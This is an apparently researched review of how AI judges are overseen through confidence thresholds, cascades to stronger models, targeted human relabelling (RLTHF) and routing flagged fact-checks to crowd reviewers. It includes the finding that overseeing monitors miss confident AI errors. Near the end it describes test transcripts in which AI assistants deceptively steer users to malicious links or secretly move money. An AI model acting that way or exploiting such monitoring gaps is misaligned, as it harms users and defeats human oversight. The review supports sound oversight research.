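No threshold would have worked in some of these cases. On two of the datasets, which had 77 and 20 options per question, the smaller model got 30% to 60% wrong even among the 5% of answers it was most confident in. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option, so that every possible answer was wrong, and their full system still answered about 60% of the questions. They say that no guarantee is possible for a change nobody has seen before.

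Reviewing only the abstained cases can't show whether such a change has made the accepted verdicts worse. People check verdicts the judge is sure of only in the calibration set, which is in effect a single random audit done before the judge starts work. To renew the guarantee, people have to label a fresh random sample of current cases, including the confident ones.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Jung and colleagues assume that the judge generally disagrees with people less often as its confidence rises. With GPT-4 as the judge, Jin and colleagues found ranges of confidence where agreement did not increase as confidence rose, even with Simulated Annotators. They propose training a separate small network to score cases, penalizing it whenever it ranks a case where the judge and people disagree above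 one where they agree.

The stopping rule protects the guarantee from some of this but reduces coverage. In one run by Saeed and colleagues, the search ended when the strictest threshold failed, although looser ones would have passed.

### Escalating to a stronger AI

Later work on cascades has used much stronger models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. When JEV was unsure, the case went to GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much. An AI again made the final decision, and the paper leaves a last stage of human review to future work.

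Li, Miao and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs of answers to set the confidence threshold at 0.9, then tested it on 1,610 new pairs. JEV sent 31.5% of these to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs it had judged wrongly. The cascade scored 93.4% at 41% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 92.5%. The cascade could beat GPT-6, the stronger model, because JEV got some pairs right that GPT-6 got wrong.

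Most of these pairs came from RewardBench, an ordinary preference test on which JEV was already about as good as GPT-6. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, it had to escalate 65%. The researchers then ran the cascade live on two new sets of difficult questions, after choosing a threshold for each from 100 labelled pairs. JEV alone got 76.1% right. The cascade got 90.2%, the same as GPT-6, but it escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

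The study also supports using an upper bound on risk. When Li, Miao and colleagues repeatedly drew small labelled samples and chose a threshold from the accuracy loss measured on each one, the cascade was more than two points less accurate than GPT-6 in 40% to 50% of draws. A rule that allowed for sampling error cut that share to about 5% with around 100 labels.

Confidence was much less useful on free text with nothing to check it against. Li, Miao and colleagues gave three judges 200 general chatbot responses and asked whether each contained made-up information. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%, all close to chance, though their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

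A threshold search like Jung and colleagues' should expose this problem if the calibration set contains such responses. Nearly half the verdicts would disagree with the labels at every threshold, so the judge would have to abstain on everything. The danger is in reusing a threshold of 0.9 because it worked well on another kind of task.

Misleading style caused the same problem to a lesser extent. Among verdicts JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was written more elaborately, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was.

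A second AI can correct such errors only if it receives the case and doesn't make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models at grading work against written criteria. On JEV's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points.

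Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. Human raters often follow conventions that the written criteria don't mention, and every AI judge would miss those. Whatever the cause, the models' agreement is weak evidence that a confident verdict matches what people would say. Li, Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 2,332 cases on which JEV was completely certain. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of them, so sending them all to GPT-6 would have corrected almost nothing. About 50 of the verdicts were wrong according to the benchmarks' labels, though some of those labels are mistaken. Finding the real errors requires checking the cases against something other than another model's opinion, such as a careful human review.

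### Choosing among many answers

Jung and colleagues gave their judges two answers at a time, but developers often want the best of ten or twenty. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's confidence tracks its agreement with humans less well as the number of candidates grows. The judge has to spread its probability over more answers, so even a clear favourite may get a low confidence score.

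To measure this, they computed the agreement rate at 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold had lower agreement than a looser one. A result of 0 means perfect order and 0.5 means random order. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty, while the share of runs in which the one-stage method met its target fell from 82% to 50%. That drop is surprising because, in theory, when testing stops at the first failure, a badly ordered score should reduce coverage rather than cause missed targets.

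Their remedy has two stages:

1. The judge ranks the candidates. The method keeps a shortlist just long enough to include the human favourite in about 90% of calibration cases.
2. The judge picks one answer from the shortlist if its lead over the runner-up is large enough. The high-to-low search sets the required lead, with a tolerance of 10%.

Multiplying the two 90% figures gives a target of 81% agreement. This combined guarantee relies on the further assumption that the shortlist doesn't become less reliable as the lead grows.

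With ten candidates, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people 54% to 60% of the time across four datasets when it judged every case. The two-stage method accepted 64% to 72% of cases and met the 81% target in 95% to 97% of runs. A one-stage version with the same confidence score accepted 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in 72% to 79% of runs. Li, Zhou and colleagues also built cascades of three increasingly large models. As in the original method, an uncertain case goes to a stronger AI, and the last judge may abstain. These cascades covered 77% to 81% of TL;DR cases.

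### A web search before a person

A judge may also be unsure because it lacks a fact that it could look up. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, asked small models to decide whether answers to factual questions were correct, without showing them the right answers. The judge first decides from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web, reads the top three results and decides again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains and flags the case for human review.

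With the search, the judges abstained on far fewer cases. At a 20% tolerance for errors, a judge based on Qwen3-8B accepted 7% of cases from the Natural Questions dataset without the search and 82% with it. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters went from 40% to 85%. A small model wrote the answers in these tests. When a model with 70 billion parameters wrote them, no judge accepted more than 53% of cases on either dataset at the same tolerance.

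The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the tolerance for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. This also held for one judge on two datasets when the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, although many of the top results had changed. The mathematical guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main experiments chose the best of many pairs.

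A 20% tolerance, however, allows many errors. If a judge accepts 82 of every 100 cases, about 16 of its verdicts could be wrong without exceeding the tolerance, and no person would review them. At a 5% tolerance, the Qwen3-8B judge accepted 12% of the small model's answers on TriviaQA, the easiest dataset, and almost none on the other three, so people would have to review nearly everything.

The search settles cases where a quick look at the web is enough, so the cases left for people are probably slower to check than average. In 14% to 29% of cases, reading the search results made the judge less certain.

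People had very little part in the experiment. For the main results, another language model compared the answers with reference answers to decide which were correct, and the researchers calibrated the judges against its decisions. Badshah and colleagues did not carry out the human review either. They left the flagged cases out of the evaluation, so their results show how many cases would go to a person but not how well that person would judge them.

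## RLTHF: human labels for the training examples the AI probably got wrong

In "Trust or Escalate", human labels set the judge's threshold but don't change the judge itself. In *RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people relabel the training examples that an AI had probably labelled wrongly, then trained a new judge on the corrections.

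Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, had in mind companies that want to adapt a chatbot to their own needs. Often only a company's own experts are allowed to read its data, and they don't have time to compare a hundred thousand pairs of answers. The researchers also see an advantage in not having to show all of that data to outside labellers.

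### Ranking the AI's labels

The method works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose language model reads a description of the task and the criteria for a good answer, then picks the better answer in every pair. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.
2. A smaller model trains on these labels as a reward model.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs it trained on, and the method ranks them by how strongly its scores agree with the labels.
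4. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and on the AI labels most likely to be right. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

The ranking uses the reward gap, the score of the answer the AI chose minus the score of the one it rejected:

$$\Delta = r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})$$

A reward model's scores can contradict the labels it was trained on because the model mostly learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If GPT-4o's labels usually favoured summaries that mention the main point of a post, the reward model learns to score such summaries highly. A label that favours a summary without the main point then gets a negative gap. A gap near zero means that the learned patterns don't clearly separate the two answers.

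### The elbow, the knee and the reflection point

The gaps fall steeply at the top of the ranking, level off, and then fall steeply again towards the bottom. The elbow is where the first steep stretch ends, and the pairs above it are the ones the AI most likely labelled correctly. The knee is where the second steep stretch begins, and wrong labels become common below it. Both points are rough estimates, since in real use nobody knows which labels are wrong.

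The reflection point is where the gap is the negative of the gap at the elbow. If the elbow is at +2, the reflection point is at −2. Below it, the reward model scores the rejected answer so far above the chosen one that the method treats the label as backwards and flips it without human review. People start labelling at the reflection point and work up towards the knee.

The table shows 12 invented pairs in a round with time for two human labels. The third column would be unknown in practice.

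| Pair | Reward gap | AI's label | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.0 | right | trains the next reward model |
| B | +3.1 | wrong | trains the next reward model |
| C (elbow) | +2.0 | right | trains the next reward model |
| D | +1.7 | right | trains the next reward model |
| E | +1.5 | right | trains the next reward model |
| F | +1.3 | right | left out this round |
| G | +1.1 | wrong | left out this round |
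| H (knee) | +0.9 | right | left out this round |
| I | −0.3 | right | left out this round |
| J | −1.2 | wrong | a person labels it |
| K | −1.9 | wrong | a person labels it |
| L | −2.8 | wrong | flipped automatically |

The back-off ratio sets how far above the knee a pair must be for the method to accept its AI label. With a ratio of 60%, the method leaves out the lowest three of the five pairs from D to H. A higher ratio gives cleaner training data but less variety. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used 60% for the first three rounds, then 40%, 20% and 10%, because the labels improve over the rounds.

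The amplification ratio is the number of times each human label appears in the training data. At the default of four, the next reward model trains on five AI labels and four copies of each of the two human labels. A few corrections would otherwise have little effect among thousands of AI labels. But too many copies make the reward model overfit to the pairs people labeled, and a ratio of eight did worse than four.

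People correct two of the five wrong labels in the table, and the automatic flip corrects one more. Pair G may fall to the bottom of a later ranking and go to a person then. Pair B is harder to catch because its wrong label helps train the next reward model.

To save more human time, the researchers ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. People labelled 4% of that quarter in each round, and the final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset.

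### Accuracy and the random baseline

The experiments used two public datasets. HH-RLHF has 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries. On new pairs from HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o alone to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. A reward model trained on the fully relabelled data reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

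Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues compared this with adding the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. When humans labeled 6% of the pairs, RLTHF raised accuracy 15.9 times as much per human label as random selection did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that labeling random pairs raised accuracy by only about one point on HH-RLHF and less than two on TL;DR.

If a quarter of the AI's labels are wrong, people who relabel a random 6% of pairs correct only about 1.5% of the dataset. Even if they relabelled only wrong pairs, they would correct just 6%, but accuracy on HH-RLHF rose by nearly 15 points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the reward model applying what it learned to pairs that people hadn't labelled.

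This depends heavily on the two ratios. In a separate test, the researchers started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini and ran five rounds with parts of the method switched off. The table gives the reward model's accuracy.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Five rounds with human labels, but no amplification or back-off | 75.8% | 76.0% |
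| Five rounds of the full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels alone were barely better than no human labels. The random baseline only mixed human labels with the AI's, and Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues themselves call it a strawman. A fairer test would also repeat the random labels four times and remove doubtful AI labels. Until someone runs that test, no one can attribute the factor of 15.9 to the choice of pairs alone.

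*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from targeting in a different set-up. A chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, a selection rule picked the pairs of answers the chatbot should learn most from, and an AI judge labelled only those pairs. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the rule did no better than random selection when the judge was a strong reward model, and worse when the judge was GPT-5 mini. Selection also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. The study tested only one selection rule and models with up to 7 billion parameters.

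The results are compatible. In RLTHF, pairs that aren't selected keep AI labels that may be wrong, so a good ranking can identify mistakes to correct. Oh and colleagues trained only on freshly labelled pairs, so there were no existing mistakes to find. Targeting may be more useful for finding wrong labels than for finding informative examples.

### Better than full human labelling?

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots on the labels. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model already trained to imitate good answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows how often each trained chatbot's answers beat the starting model's.

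| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling on both datasets. The researchers attribute this to noise and bias in human labels, which tend to be concentrated around the knee. The back-off ratio keeps some of the pairs in that region out of the reward model's training, so the labels the model then gives to the whole dataset are cleaner than the originals.

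However, some of the "human" labels in these experiments were the reverse of what people had chosen. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which changed 25% of the labels on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. They used the edited labels as the ground truth for every experiment. When the method called for a person to label an example, they took the edited label from the dataset instead of collecting a new one.

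The researchers edited the labels because a careless human label looks much like a hard pair, so RLTHF would select many careless labels and spread the mistakes. The edited labels also produced better chatbots. With the original labels, the win rates for full human labelling were only 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on TL;DR.

Still, the accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because the 89.6% measures agreement with human labels after an AI had overruled a quarter of them. The editing removed labels that didn't fit the patterns a reward model could learn, which probably made the resulting labels easier for the next reward model to reproduce. Some of the reversed labels must have been mistakes, but others may have been the sincere choices of people with unusual preferences.

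An AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also scored the final chatbots by comparing their answers, with instructions to rank them as most humans would. The researchers chose it over GPT-4 because AI judges tend to favour their own output and GPT models had supplied the first labels. With about 4,000 test prompts, chance alone could move each win rate by about 1.5 points in either direction, so RLTHF's leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over full human labelling are fairly small.

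Oh and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about win rates from AI judges. When they trained chatbots against a weak reward model, in some cases it rated the new answers better more than 90% of the time while the chatbots' scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by more than ten points. The same model supplied both the training labels and the win rates, which Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues avoided by bringing in Claude.

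### What people never see

The reward model determines which pairs people label. The rounds used a quarter of the data, and people labelled about 24% of the pairs in that quarter on HH-RLHF and 28% on TL;DR. Every final label in the other three quarters came from the reward model.

People don't check the automatic flips either. The method also avoids sending people the pairs between the elbow and the knee, where Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues expect the AI's labels to be right only slightly more than half the time. They consider human labels inefficient there, which is surprising, because at that accuracy nearly half of the human labels would correct a mistake.

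Before the first round of human labelling, people check whether they agree with the AI on a sample of less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the confident region at the top of the ranking. If they mostly disagree, the company rewrites the AI's instructions, though the researchers never saw this happen.

This resembles a random audit, but the sample is tiny. On HH-RLHF, 0.1% is 161 pairs, or about 40 if the share applies only to the quarter in use. If a particular kind of mistake affects 1% of confident labels, a sample of 161 has a 20% chance of containing no examples of it, and a sample of 40 has a 67% chance. The check can reveal that the AI has badly misunderstood the task, and the researchers use it only for that purpose.

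A consistent bias could survive the process. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 pairs the longer answer contains a factual error, and the AI chooses it anyway in 95 of them. If longer answers also win most of the other pairs, the reward model learns to favour length. People then rarely check the 95 wrong labels because they rank high, while the method might flip the five correct ones because they rank low. People checking a sample of confident labels might still agree with about nine in ten, which would not look like a serious problem.

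The ranking finds labels that break the AI's usual pattern, so it catches noise well, but it can hide errors when the pattern itself is wrong. *Targeting Misalignment*, a later paper, instead sends humans the answers on which the chatbot and the reward model conflict, on the theory that both lack the relevant knowledge. It reports that this human feedback improves alignment even with a biased reward model. The method could catch a bias that only one of the two models has, but if both favour longer answers, they may not conflict.

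RLTHF gives the people it consults real influence because it uses their labels to retrain the reward model, which changes both the next ranking and the final labels. On HH-RLHF, there are about 17 final labels for every human label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also uses human-checked labels to guide AI labelling on a large scale. The influence of human labels in RLTHF also makes mistakes more harmful, since a person's mistake enters the training data four times and can spread to pairs that nobody checked.

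### Sending the hard pairs to a stronger AI

RLTHF labels a fixed dataset before the chatbot trains, so there is time to wait for human labels. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps writing new answers that need scores straight away. "Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain", by Xu, Lu and colleagues, routes uncertain cases at this stage, but to DeepSeek-R1 instead of a person.

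For each prompt, the chatbot writes four answers, which make six pairs. The reward model estimates how far one answer in each pair leads the other, and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides the pair instead, and its verdict counts as a lead of 2, a deficit of 2 or a tie. An answer's training score is its average lead over the others:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d_{ij}$$

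Here $K$ is the number of answers and $d_{ij}$ is the lead of answer $i$ over answer $j$. If the reward model gives an answer leads of 1, 2 and 0 over the other three, the answer's score is 1. If the first comparison is uncertain and DeepSeek-R1 prefers the other answer, the leads become −2, 2 and 0. The score then drops to 0, and training no longer favours that answer.

The rule flags unfamiliar pairs but not close calls. Xu, Lu and colleagues reason that a stronger judge can help when the reward model has seen too little similar data, but not when people's preferences are divided. Familiar but contested pairs therefore stay with the small reward model, even though the question of whose preferences count matters most for these pairs.

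Across all of RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while sending random pairs raised it to 77.1%. DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge the uncertain pairs than the random ones, which suggests that the uncertain pairs were harder.

The effect on the trained chatbots was much smaller. The table shows the results with the most routing that Xu, Lu and colleagues tried in training. The first two columns are win rates against older GPT-4 models, with the second corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a score out of ten. AI judges scored all three tests.

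| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 17.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, at random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from training with the reward model. Routing by uncertainty added 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, where each result has a confidence interval of about ±2 points. One run with less random routing matched the best MT-Bench score.

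In this pipeline, people work only before training starts. They supplied about 7,000 preference labels for building and testing the reward model, and the researchers chose the threshold and wrote the judge's instructions. Training then produced about 117,000 pairs, of which up to 21,000 went to DeepSeek-R1 and none to a person. If DeepSeek-R1 gets a flagged pair wrong, people don't see the error, just as they don't see the reward model's errors on unflagged pairs. The chatbot also trains against the routing rule, which creates the pressure described for Christiano's proposal.

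Speed is one reason to use an AI here. At the highest routing rate, about 276 pairs per batch went to the judge. A person taking a minute per pair would need more than four and a half hours for each batch, and training would have to wait or continue without the verdicts. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) also routes pairs only among AIs, by predicting which of several reward models is most likely to judge a given pair correctly.

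DeepSeek-R1's verdicts affect the chatbot but aren't used to retrain the reward model, which may stay just as uncertain about similar pairs. Xu, Lu and colleagues call such retraining a natural extension. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators and adding the labels to the reward model's data. The annotators could label the pairs between training runs, so that no run has to wait for them.

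## Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment: people rate what the AI is unsure about

The tests of "Trust or Escalate" and RLTHF had no people reviewing flagged cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave flagged cases to hundreds of crowd workers and measured how well they did. The workers had to decide whether a sentence written by a chatbot was true. The researchers call routing cases by the AI's confidence "confidence-based hybridization".

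### Fifty samples and a vote

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the app was still called Bard. A typical example is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

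The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that learned from fact-checks written by people. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes as evidence, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. One false claim made the whole sentence inaccurate.

To get a confidence score, the researchers ran the judge 50 times on each sentence. A program threw out the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the judge's final verdict, and the share of runs that produced it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 runs produce the verdict "accurate", the confidence is 0.61. If 21 do, it is 0.64. Jain and colleagues settled on flagging every sentence at or below 0.62, so a person would rate the sentence in the first case, and the AI's verdict would stand in the second.

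The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. In the first wave, 475 people rated sentences from the whole set, using web searches but no help from the AI. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority decided.

### Thirty more right answers, and 125 errors out of sight

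The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences and the human majority on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences the routing rule flagged, people were more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% to 60.5%. Using the human verdict on the flagged sentences and the AI's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, a small but statistically significant gain over the AI alone.

Jain and colleagues report accuracies for the whole set and for the flagged sentences. From these, we can calculate the number of errors among the flagged sentences and among the rest, which people would not review.

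| | Sentences | AI's errors | People's errors | Errors with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 111 | 80 | 80 |
| Unflagged | 1,638 | 125 | 292 | 125 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 372 | 205 |

Flagging is a good way to use human time. The 280 flagged sentences are 15% of the total but contain 47% of the AI's errors, or about 110, whereas 280 sentences drawn at random would contain about 34. But the other 53% of the errors, about 125, are in unflagged sentences, where the AI's verdict stands. Even if people had judged every flagged sentence perfectly, the pipeline's accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

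Handing the unflagged sentences to the same people would have made things worse. By the same calculation, they were right on about 82% of them and the AI on about 92%, so the switch would have added some 167 errors. (An appendix to the paper gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. That would put people at about 87% on the unflagged sentences, still below the AI.)

A higher threshold would show people more of the AI's errors, but in this experiment the pipeline was more accurate than the AI alone only at thresholds below 0.74. A threshold of 0.75 would have sent people 611 sentences, more than twice as many, with no gain in accuracy. A developer who sets the threshold to maximize accuracy will therefore send people far fewer sentences, which gives them less oversight of the AI.

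A random audit of the unflagged sentences would need more accurate reviewers than this crowd. The crowd majority was wrong on about 292 of those sentences and the AI on about 125, so at most 30% of their disagreements could have been the AI's mistakes, and an auditor would have to separate these from a larger number of crowd mistakes. The AI's errors could be counted only because trained fact-checkers had labelled all 1,918 sentences, which a company running the pipeline every day would not normally pay for.

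The 89.3% is also slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold for giving close to the best result on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. The gain doesn't depend on that exact threshold, since a range of lower ones also beat the AI, but it might be smaller on new sentences.

### What to show the reviewer

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues asked whether the AI could help people with the very sentences it was unsure about. It isn't obvious that it could, because people were already better than the AI on them. The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work:

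- the search results alone
- search results and evidence, meaning the quotes the AI had selected
- six displays that added some combination of its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence, or showed the verdict without the evidence
- a "debate", with one full write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate

Of the nine displays compared, only search results with evidence clearly helped. Individual raters who saw them were right on 73.3% of the flagged sentences, compared with 67.3% for those working alone. The statistical evidence for this improvement is moderate. The p-value was 0.023, but with nine displays, the chance that at least one would differ that much by luck could be as high as one in five.

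Splitting the flagged sentences by whether the AI was right shows why the fuller displays did not do better. The last two columns of the table are calculated as if a single rater's verdict replaced the AI's on every flagged sentence. The 45% is also calculated, from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.

| What the rater saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | AI errors corrected, of 111 | Right verdicts overturned, of 169 |
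|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 68 | 49 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 71 | 35 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 50 | 24 |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher than that of people working alone, though the difference could easily be chance. But they corrected about 18 fewer of the AI's errors. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed that the reviewers had become much worse at correcting the AI, which was their job.

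Showing the verdict and its confidence without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. This seems odd at first, because the confidence was never above 62% on a flagged sentence, and raters were told on the display that they could treat it as the chance that the AI was right and that the verdict could be wrong. Showing only the verdict also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount.

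Evidence was the only display that made reviewers more accurate where the AI was right without making them less accurate where it was wrong. Most of the gain came from reviewers overturning fewer correct verdicts. They corrected only about three more of the AI's errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The debate display neither helped nor harmed. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored it because it was twice as long as any other display and the AI had no training in arguing both sides. The researchers also repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for raters who got at least 80% right, but this didn't eliminate over-reliance. People working alone did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still made errors by following it.

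People can rely on advice too little as well as too much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran a separate online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A pipeline that shows people confident verdicts may therefore get less independent checking of those verdicts, including any that are wrong.

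### Practice changes the answer

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to test how evidence affected a majority vote, so they ran the evidence display again and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The majority was right on 84.5% of the flagged sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, this gave the pipeline an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unaided majority in the first wave.

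By calculation, the pipeline now made about 168 errors, of which roughly three quarters (125) were in unflagged sentences. Helping the reviewers does not reduce those 125 errors, so they make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

The two-point gain probably overstates the value of evidence, because some of the people who saw the evidence had practised and those in the first wave had not. Jain and colleagues also raise this possibility. In the second wave, where both groups worked over the same few days, evidence raised individual accuracy on flagged sentences by six points, which is a gain of about 0.9 points over the whole set.

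The last wave suggests even less benefit from evidence. It covered all 1,918 sentences, with an average of 471 people in each of four groups, drawn from the same pool of raters. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Many had done similar tasks by then, including fact-checking for other teams, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. The pipeline reached 90.3% accuracy with an unaided majority and 90.5% with evidence, a difference that could be chance.

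The fullest display, which showed the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual reviewers' accuracy on the flagged sentences from 74.1% without AI help to 70.0%. That was still better than the AI's own 60.5%.

It makes sense that help lost its value, because by the last wave people working alone did slightly better on the flagged sentences than people with evidence had done in the second wave. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best mix of people and AI is a "moving target". In learning-to-defer terms, the reviewer's chance of being right, $h(x)$, depends on practice and on what the screen shows, so an estimate from last year's reviewers can be wrong for this year's.

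The best threshold for flagging cases changed little as raters gained practice. Jain and colleagues tried other thresholds with the more skilled raters, and the best one was still below 0.75 for every display they tested. These raters did better on the flagged cases, but flagging many more cases would not have improved accuracy.

### Other tasks and newer models

The AI judge in this experiment and the chatbot it checked are both old now. Rishub Jain has since led two follow-up studies with newer models, the second at a nonprofit called Sampura Research. According to its launch post, *Sampura Research*, people who left Google DeepMind founded the nonprofit to continue this work.

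In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the AI and about 420 crowd workers. The questions covered general knowledge, reasoning, long texts and detecting deceptive behaviour. The AI alone got 68.9% right, people alone 49.9% and the best routing rule 69.3%. A gain that small over the AI alone could easily be chance. Routing to unaided people helped most on questions that require a web search, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. Jain and colleagues also found a gain of 1.6 points, but here it amounts to three questions out of 180.

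The deception tests matter more for oversight. The task was to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, for example by steering a user towards a malicious link or secretly moving money. GPT-5-mini's confidence on these tests was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. In one of the three sets, it was wrong about 40% of the time and still highly confident. A confidence-based rule would have picked out its mistakes no better than chance. People caught some deceptions that the AI missed, particularly those that relied on social manipulation, such as coaxing someone into finding a researcher's email address, but the rule could not have identified those transcripts.

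Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also tried having the AI split each question into smaller ones and ask people only about the parts it was unsure of. This helped with web searches but gave the wrong answer in all 17 deception cases. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a bad link during a conversation about gardening. The case was split into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and cats. None was about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously, so the person had no chance to say that it was. Letting the AI decide which parts of a case people check can hide an error as completely as not flagging the case.

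Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for better routing rules in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 AI safety questions from eight datasets and compared groups of three people with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The groups got 62.5% right and Sonnet got 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. The rules they tested got almost none of that gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and answer source, even the rule that turned out best in each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

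In some of the missed corrections, the AI was confident but wrong. One dataset asks whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it as unsafe. Shi and colleagues ran Sonnet five times on each question and, as in the Google DeepMind experiment, used agreement between runs as the measure of confidence. On 39 unsafe tasks, Sonnet approved the task all five times, while the human majority correctly refused. Sonnet's answer was kept because its five runs agreed.

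Routing again helped most on web searches, but only with the weaker judge, Sonnet. Sonnet alone got 81.2% of those questions right, and up to 86.2% with help from people. Gemini alone got 89.2% right, and people added at most 0.4 points.

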